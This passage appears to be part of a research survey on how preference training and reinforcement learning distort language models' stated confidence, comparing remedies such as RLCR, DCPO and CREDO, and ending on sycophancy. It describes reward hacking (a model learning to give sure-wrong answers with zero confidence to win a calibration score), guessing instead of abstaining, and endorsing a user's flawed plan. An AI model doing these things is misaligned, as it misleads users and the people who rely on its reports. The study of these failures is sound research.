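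The repair also calibrates models less well when developers push for more accuracy. A second version trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers, and added a penalty for calibration error. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 9.0%, compared with 2.4% after the simpler repair. Xiao and colleagues propose that a model can't be perfectly calibrated once its accuracy passes some threshold, though they can't calculate that threshold for a given network. They studied only multiple-choice questions and leave free-form answers to later work.

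The paper describes miscalibration after preference training as universal, but its choice of models weakens that claim. The researchers picked four models that were notably badly calibrated and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests. Preference training evidently doesn't always leave a model as overconfident as these four.

Studies also disagree about whether the preference stage causes most of the miscalibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues from theory that supervised fine-tuning gives well-calibrated confidence because it maximises the likelihood of the data, while DPO and reinforcement learning produce overconfidence by exploiting the reward. It proposes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to repair this. But Zhu and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Large Language Models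 Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. Both views may be partly right. Fine-tuning on correct answer letters rewards a model for giving those letters accurate probabilities, but fine-tuning on an assistant's fluent prose doesn't directly reward it for accurately judging how likely it is to be right.

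### Reward models that prefer a high number

Collapse concerns token probabilities, but users mostly see text, and a reward model can favour confident text directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They added a line to each response with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and included an instruction explaining the scale. They then recorded which response got the higher reward from ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and from Tulu-2-DPO, a model trained with DPO, whose own probabilities imply a reward.

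| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better against worse response, text alone | 2,737 to 231 | 2,240 to 745 |
| Better response with low confidence against worse with high | 1,198 to 1,754 | 1,922 to 1,063 |
| Same better response, high against low confidence | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Same worse response, high against low confidence | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |

A random number reversed ArmoRM's preference in the second row. Tulu-2-DPO still preferred the better response in most pairs, though by a smaller margin. Both models preferred high confidence on good responses, which would be harmless on its own, but in the last row they also preferred it on bad responses.

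The experiment tested reward models, not people. Leng and colleagues note that preference data sets generally lack requests for confidence scores, so annotators' choices probably did not directly train the models to reward a stated confidence of "9". The models may have generalised from annotators' choices of confidently worded answers, but appending numbers to finished text can't show whether they did.

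It is less clear than the paper's summary suggests that the bias reaches the policy. The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO) made calibration worse than in the fine-tuned starting model, but its detailed results for stated confidence are mixed. Each model was tested on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. PPO improved calibration, measured as a lower expected calibration error (ECE), in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B and 4 of 12 for Mistral-7B.

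Rising accuracy explains some of the improvement. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, and rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. In that case, it stayed nearly certain of its answers, and its ECE fell because more of them were right.

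Ordinary PPO prompts did not include a request for a confidence score, so the team added one to a quarter of the single-turn prompts in a further run, which gave the reward model's bias more chance to affect training. The reward model was unchanged. Calibration error (ECE) was higher than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama and 6 of 12 for Mistral. On science questions that the Llama model answered directly, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer helped to identify mistakes. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward model's bias can make stated confidence less reliable, at least in one model and when training prompts include a request for it.

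### Two ways to change the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. PPO-M changes the reward model before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Take existing pairs of chosen and rejected responses, keeping those where the difference in quality is large.
2. Make two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score.
3. Fine-tune the existing reward model to prefer the high score on the chosen response and the low score on the rejected one.
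4. Run PPO with the new reward model, asking for a confidence score in some of the prompts.

For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, with high and low scores $h$ and $l$, the fine-tuning in step 3 minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward. Before this step, the Llama reward model preferred high confidence on rejected responses by 2,785 to 177. Afterwards, it preferred low confidence by 1,855 to 1,127, and it was about as good as before at picking the better text. The method needs no answer key, which makes it cheap, but it treats "chosen" as a substitute for "correct". If both responses to a question are wrong, the reward model still learns to want high confidence on the more attractive one.

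PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output during training. The program removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With the confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Suppose the running average reward is 1 and a migration plan scores 2. Stating 90% confidence raises the plan's reward to 2.8, and stating 10% lowers it to 1.2. If the plan scores only 0.5, stating 90% confidence lowers its reward to 0.1, and stating 10% raises it to 0.9. The running average moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's mean reward, so the standard for a good response rises as the policy improves.

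The formula is linear in $s$, which creates the same problem as absolute error. A policy does best by stating 100% confidence when it expects a response even slightly above average, and 0% when it expects one slightly below. PPO-C can therefore teach a model to lower its confidence in weak responses, but developers would have to reward confidence with a proper scoring rule to get calibrated probabilities.

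PPO-C nevertheless lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons across the two models, and PPO-M did so in 23. On the school mathematics problems, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.19 with PPO-M and 0.15 with PPO-C, with no loss of accuracy. Scores on two tests of conversation and instruction-following barely changed. Discrimination improved much less reliably. The Llama model's AUROC was lower with PPO-M than with ordinary PPO in 7 of 12 comparisons, so much of the gain in ECE came from the model stating lower confidence, with little improvement in how well its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones.

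A version for DPO did better on this point. It adds the two confidence terms from PPO-M to the usual DPO objective. When a Mistral model was trained further this way, AUROC rose in all 12 comparisons. On mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.60 after further DPO training on the same data without the confidence terms.

### Belief, or the choice of what to say

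Poor calibration in token probabilities is arguably not a loss of judgement. A base model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, while a trained policy's probabilities describe which response it will give. If a model has an 80% belief in A and a 20% belief in B, a helpful assistant should answer "A", or "probably A", to everyone who asks, rather than tell one user in five that the answer is B. A policy that always picks A looks badly overconfident on a calibration curve, although its underlying belief may be unchanged.

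The calculation with $\beta = 3$ supports this argument, since 70% still rose to 89% when evaluators wanted only correct answers. The success of temperature scaling also fits, because adjusting a single number could not restore calibration if the probabilities no longer reflected how likely each answer was to be right. But users with access to token probabilities lose a fairly reliable measure of uncertainty, which pretraining provided by scoring those probabilities with the logarithmic rule. Preference training removes this incentive for accurate probabilities without creating one for accurate stated confidence, because a reward model won't necessarily score "70%" above "90%" when 70% is accurate.

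If belief survives preference training, other methods should be able to recover it. The DPO result is some evidence for this, because the added confidence terms made the stated numbers more informative while accuracy hardly changed. The training data contained preferences between other responses and no answers to the test questions, which makes it less likely that the terms taught the model something new about which answers are good. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model's internal state at the point where it writes its confidence. Before calibration training, that state favoured a high number whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, the states for right and wrong answers were clearly separated. The paper concludes that the signal already existed in the pretrained model and that training improved how the model put it into words. This agrees with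 the stable truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B, but the study starts from a pretrained model, so it can't show how much of the signal survives preference training.

### Asking for a number

The simplest way to measure a belief that survives preference training is to ask the model how confident it is. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models with instruction training. On three sets of factual questions, asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for a number often cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. The result suggested that preference training had made token probabilities less reliable but left stated confidence as a better measure. However, the study compared the two measures only in finished models, so it could not show whether stated confidence had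 been better or worse before training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made that comparison on newer models and got a less encouraging result. They tested base and instruction-trained versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the ECE of the answer-letter probabilities from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's, raised it further to 0.22. The effect varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma model was 58% accurate, and its ECE would also be 0.42 if it were always certain of its choice.

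Calibration was still poor when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Average ECE was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the trained models with the chat template, and it rose in all six. Part of the conflict with the 2023 result comes from a difference in the tests. Tian and colleagues asked about answers that the models had given, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each model rate all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that gave 86% to every option would get an ECE of 0.61. The second test therefore penalises models for failing to reject wrong answers that they might never have chosen. This is a reasonable test for a model that has to judge several migration plans, but it is a weaker guide to how far to trust the one answer a user receives.

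Base models' stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that the scores cluster on a few values and separate right from wrong answers less well than the same models' token probabilities. So some of the overconfidence in a finished assistant was already present in the base model. Calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that a plain request gave highly overconfident numbers, while asking a model to spread its probability over several possible answers, which prevents it from giving 90% to each, gave significantly better calibration in every model tested.

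Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed the trained models the same question and answer, with the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 0.18 higher. When the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. A tendency to agree with users would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. The gap in stated percentages was under two points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B.

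Kadavath and colleagues point out that a base model gets no explicit signal of whether it wrote a piece of text. The chat template provides that signal. The truth of an answer doesn't depend on whose turn it appears in, so a difference in confidence between turns can't come only from the model's assessment of the answer. A simple precaution is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. This reduced overconfidence without retraining, although the trained models remained worse calibrated than their base versions.

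## Rewards for correct answers and for accurate confidence

A correctness reward avoids reward models' bias toward confident wording, but it does not reward accurate stated confidence. A right answer scores 1 whether the model adds "60% sure" or "99% sure", and a wrong answer scores 0 either way. Any change in stated confidence under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is therefore a by-product of training for accuracy.

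### Why guessing pays

Suppose one of 20 settings caused a database migration to fail, and the model has no idea which. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other response gets 0, naming a setting at random gets 0.05 on average, while admitting that it doesn't know gets 0. Training therefore makes guessing more common, so users get a definite answer that is wrong 95% of the time.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some false statements even when the text is accurate, because no pattern lets a model infer an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. They add that later training fails to remove these errors partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, so developers who select models by their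 scores end up with models that guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure loses one point on average by answering, and a model that is 95% sure gains half a point. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people grade models, but the arithmetic is the same for a training reward. Such a reward teaches a model which side of the threshold it is on, but it doesn't teach it to tell 91% from 99%.

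### Confidence during correctness training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it on mathematics problems with a correctness reward. The developer had already post-trained the model, so the comparison isolates the effect of this additional training. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

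Their evidence that calibration got worse is less clear. Across five mathematics tests, ECE for the same kind of confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The team relies instead on a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula it can't exceed ECE, yet after training it does, so they must have normalised the two differently. The fall in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is easier to interpret. It means confidence became slightly less useful for finding mistakes.

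Stated confidence doesn't always change in the same way. Three other papers measured it in Qwen3-8B before and after RLVR while testing their own remedies: *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The models trained on mathematics in every row except the third.

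| Study | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics, after training on code | 44% → 56% | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
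| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | General reasoning | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee | Other reasoning and facts | 51% → 47% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |

ECE always moved in the opposite direction to accuracy, as expected if the model states high confidence throughout. The effect on discrimination is unsettled. All four studies used the same model, but AUROC on mathematics fell in one, barely changed in another and rose in the other two. Fan and colleagues' figure of 0.78 also has an uncertainty of 0.06 across training runs. Both studies that tested general questions found lower AUROC on them after training, so the clearest risk is on questions unlike those in the training set.

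### A reward for an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add confidence to the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2,$$

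the correctness reward minus the Brier score. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero when $q = p$. A model that reports its confidence honestly therefore has an expected reward of $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so an answer that is more likely to be correct still earns more. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to one explanation of a failed migration and 30% to another. Its expected reward is 0.49 if it gives the first explanation with 70% confidence, about 0.41 if it gives the first with 99% confidence, and 0.09 if it gives the second with 30% confidence. If abstaining earns 0, a guess still earns slightly more, but the model earns the most from a guess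 by reporting low confidence.

Without the correctness term, the model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

Adding a correctness term doesn't rescue every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an honest model expects

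$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is about $-0.31$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore does better by failing deliberately whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if, at every confidence level $q$, the calibration penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the correctness bonus. For the Brier score the difference is $1-2q$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

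To test whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole, the team set up a task with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past draws and could either predict the next one or answer "-1" with zero confidence. After training on 10,000 examples with the Brier version, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of draws correctly with an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic version, it answered "-1" almost every time and had perfect calibration but 0% accuracy.

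The collapse didn't occur in ordinary question answering. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. The toy task gave the model an explicit way to fail and rarely gave it good odds of success, so it shows that the loophole exists but is weak evidence of how often models will learn to exploit it during training.

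### What the calibration reward changed

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a true base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the answer, so the model would often lack evidence. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense and obscure facts.

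| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR results on the other sets are good evidence that training for correctness can raise a model's stated confidence without justification. Accuracy hardly changed, but mean confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. The AUROC was 0.50, so stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

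RLCR corrected most of this on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The separate classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right, did almost as well on HotpotQA but worse elsewhere. When the models were trained on mathematics problems, the classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) but a lower one on other subjects (0.55 against 0.60). Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can use the internal representations that produced them.

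Asking for an analysis of uncertainty lowered the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis still achieved 0.09. The team also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This left ECE at 0.31, which is consistent with the limits of a single threshold.

Before RLCR training on mathematics, the researchers tried teaching the model to write better analyses, using 500 examples with commentary by a stronger model. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Most of this apparent loss of ability was a formatting problem, because the model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

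### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for correct answers and accurate confidence lowers accuracy. On AIME 2024, a model trained with RLCR was right 32.8% of the time, against 40.0% for an RLVR model that was also asked for its confidence. They attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. If confident responses are more often right, then making right responses more common also raises average confidence, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence makes right responses rarer. But they treat accuracy as fixed when they differentiate the calibration error. Raising an overconfident model's accuracy also narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so the two aims may conflict less than the proof suggests.

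Another possible explanation follows from the formula $p^2$. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.10 under a plain correctness reward but by only 0.03 under RLCR, so RLCR's incentive to improve is weakest on problems the model usually fails.

Other studies found a smaller loss of accuracy, or none. On mathematics, RLCR was 2.4 points less accurate than RLVR in Fan and colleagues' runs and 0.6 points less accurate in Lee and Lee's runs with the same model. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, RLCR was 1.2 points more accurate than RLVR. Ma and colleagues measured their large gap on a test of only 30 problems.

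Their own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), splits each response at a marker. The correctness reward adjusts only the reasoning and answer before the marker, and a second reward adjusts only the stated confidence after it. The second reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of that answer's outcome and the success rate of all the answers sampled for the question. If six of eight answers are right and both parts have equal weight, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the success rate makes the target less noisy than a single answer's outcome, which can only be right or wrong.

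DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128 over five mathematics tests, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. But DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. If six of the eight answers are right and the model can't tell which, it earns the most reward by stating 87.5% confidence in each, although the true rate is 75%. The proof that DCPO yields accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward DCPO actually uses.

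### Three remaining faults

**Narrow starting confidence.** Reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* sampled ten answers per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. If a model writes "30%" with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards that number is

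$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing it and $J$ is the model's current average reward. At a probability of 1%, even a much better number gets a very weak push. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved probability among a few favourite values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, yet its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

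The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of the answers are right, the right ones get 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which average 40%. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for every target value, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only where the answer was right. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general reasoning. AUROC rose by 4.0 and 1.9 points respectively, and accuracy did not fall. CalibSFT also improved all four other methods tested, including DCPO. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, because it lowered AUROC on general reasoning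 from 65.7% to 61.2% before reinforcement learning raised it again.

**Noisy numbers and gradients.** Fan and colleagues object to sampling the confidence as text at all. If a model that should say 70% writes "60%" half the time and "80%" the other half, its average is right but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher. Sampling also breaks the mathematical link between the model's parameters and the number, so training learns only how well each sampled number scored. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and takes the confidence directly from their relative probability:

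$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}.$$

Because $c$ changes smoothly with the parameters, training can calculate exactly how to adjust them to move $c$ towards a target. The target is again a mixture of the answer's own outcome and the group's average. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcomes differ more from the model's confidence, and this weighting improved accuracy.

Without any retraining, the researchers replaced each model's written confidence with an average over the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised the RLVR model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 but left its ECE near 0.2. The model's output probabilities therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than its written confidence did, but averaging alone did not make its confidence accurate.

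CREDO gives users finer control over which doubtful answers to reject, with 372 usable confidence cut-offs on mathematics against 15 for RLCR. Of the half of its mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for RLVR. On code the figures were 88.5%, 80.9% and 79.7%. However, users can see CREDO's confidence only after software reads the token probabilities and converts them into a percentage.

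To reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, Lee and Lee ask the model for two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer. Their method, RL-ARC, starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is for any gap between the two numbers, and if it is wrong, the penalty is for confidence in the reasoning. This is meant to stop a model from being sure of an answer it reached by doubtful steps. With Qwen3-8B, average ECE on unfamiliar question sets fell from 0.22 with RLCR to 0.17 with RL-ARC, and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

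Two other models also had lower ECE on unfamiliar questions, but their AUROC did not change. The reward may explain this, because its extra penalties favour understating confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 58% confidence. Smaller weights reduce this effect but don't remove it. Some of the drop in ECE may therefore come from a general reduction in confidence, which helps an overconfident model but doesn't help it tell which answers are wrong.

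### Before, during and after reasoning

These methods all measure confidence at the end of a response. An agent may need it earlier, to decide whether to attempt a migration or to abandon a bad line of reasoning halfway through. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of training at each of these points. Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and drew on the same collection of mathematics problems. One run trained the model to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), another rewarded it for correct answers (reinforcement learning), and a third had it write its own solutions and corrected it using the stronger model's token probabilities (on-policy distillation).

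Confidence here means how strongly the model concentrates probability on a few possible next tokens. Li and colleagues measured it before the first token of reasoning to predict which problems the model would solve, during reasoning to stop weak attempts early, and afterwards to choose which finished attempts to count in the vote on the answer.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | AIME 2024 accuracy, full token budget → 30% | Majority vote of all attempts | Vote of the most confident 10% |
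|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the most informative confidence after reasoning and the least informative before it. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, meaning it was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail. Once it had committed to an approach, its confidence quickly began to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. The distilled model's confidence was useful early on, but late in the reasoning it was higher for wrong attempts than for right ones. Using only the last 40% of each attempt raised the reinforcement-learning model's best voting result to 63.5%, though the team chose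 that range using AIME 2024, one of the four tests.

The measure taken before reasoning depends on a single token. A model trained to open every solution the same way would look confident at that token whatever the problem, so the low score may reflect habitual phrasing as much as poor judgement of difficulty. Even so, developers can't assume that a signal that identifies good finished solutions will also help an agent decide which tasks to decline.

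### From checkable questions to plans

Several of these studies tested calibration on subjects outside the training set. The baseline is again a forecast that always equals the model's overall accuracy. That accuracy was around 50% in all the tests below, so the baseline Brier score is about 0.25.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Method | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | Six other question sets | RLCR | 0.21 |
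| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Five other question sets | RLCR | 0.28 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Mathematics | General reasoning | RLCR | 0.31 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Mathematics | General reasoning | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Other reasoning and facts | RLCR | 0.26 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Other reasoning and facts | RL-ARC | 0.23 |
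| Fan and colleagues | Code | Mathematics | RLCR | 0.19 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Mathematics | CREDO | 0.14 |

Calibration carried over well from code to mathematics, where a model can often find a mistake by checking its steps, but poorly from mathematics to general questions. On general questions, RLCR did worse than the constant forecaster, and the newer methods did only slightly better. They are still useful, because nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new kind of task in advance, and RLVR alone scored between 0.46 and 0.50 on these questions. But much of the gain over RLVR comes from lower confidence overall.

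Testing calibration on a single new question set can also mislead. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model gave confidence levels between 85% and 100% on every question set, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

All these tests have answer keys, so they are only indirect evidence about plans that no program can check. Training on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs rewards a model for lower confidence when evidence is absent, and the model might also become less confident in a migration plan without a tested backup. Training on mathematics teaches a model to look for errors in its own steps, which might help it check a plan, but a plan with flawless steps can still fail because of something about the server that the model never saw.

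Damani and colleagues checked whether a model's confidence was consistent, which can be done without an answer key. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. After RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. Developers could run a similar check on a plan by asking a model, in separate conversations, how likely a migration is to finish before six and how likely it is to finish later. If the two figures add up to 150%, at least one is wrong. A total of 100% would show that the figures are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

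Fan and colleagues suggest training confidence on open-ended work by replacing the answer key with a reward model that gives graded scores. Every plan would then have a score to train against, but a calibrated confidence of 70% would be a prediction of that score, not of whether the plan will work.

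## Agreement with the user

A reward model's score can also depend on whether a response supports what the user already thinks. Preference training may then make a model's judgement of a plan depend on whose plan it is.

### One plan, three owners

A meal-delivery company might charge £8 a meal and spend £10 on cooking and delivering it. Its business plan forecasts a profit in the second year because the number of customers will have doubled, but that would double the loss. A user could show a model this plan as "my business plan", as a rival's plan, or without naming an owner. The sums are the same in all three prompts, so a model with good judgement should find the flaw every time.

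Suppose a model endorses a flawed plan 60% of the time when it is the user's own, 30% when it has no owner and 10% when it belongs to a rival. The 30% reflects ignorance or carelessness, since the prompt gives the model no one's view to agree with. The extra 30 points for the user's own plan are sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view or conduct when the facts or sound judgement don't support it. The 10% for the rival's plan may reflect sharper judgement, or only agreement with the user's presumed hope that the rival will fail. To find out, researchers could present a sound plan in the same three ways. If the model endorses that plan less often when it belongs to a rival, the owner is affecting its verdict.

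Agreement alone is therefore a poor sign of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic: the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image; the response moves towards it; and the move makes the response less accurate, less critical or less complete. A reply that admires the effort behind the plan and then points out the £2 loss on each meal doesn't meet the third condition. Neither does a change of verdict after the user reports that a new supplier has cut the cost to £6, because the evidence has changed. A change of verdict because the user writes "I'm sure it will work" meets all three. So does a reply that offers ten marketing ideas and never mentions the loss, even if every sentence is true. The researchers have tried their rule on only 48 items, so it is unclear how consistently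 people can apply it.

A reply can praise a plan and still point out that it would make a loss, or endorse the plan without praising it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether trained models represent praise and agreement in the same way. They used simple sums and facts that the model got right when the user expressed no view, so that ignorance could not explain its agreement with false claims. They compared average activations to find separate directions for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. The two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Adding the direction for false agreement to the activations of Qwen3-30B-Instruct made it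 endorse more false claims, but barely changed how often it praised the user or endorsed true claims. The activations therefore differ between two kinds of endorsement that can look the same in the text. The results also imply that training a model not to flatter users may not stop it from giving bad advice.

### Which stage of training adds it

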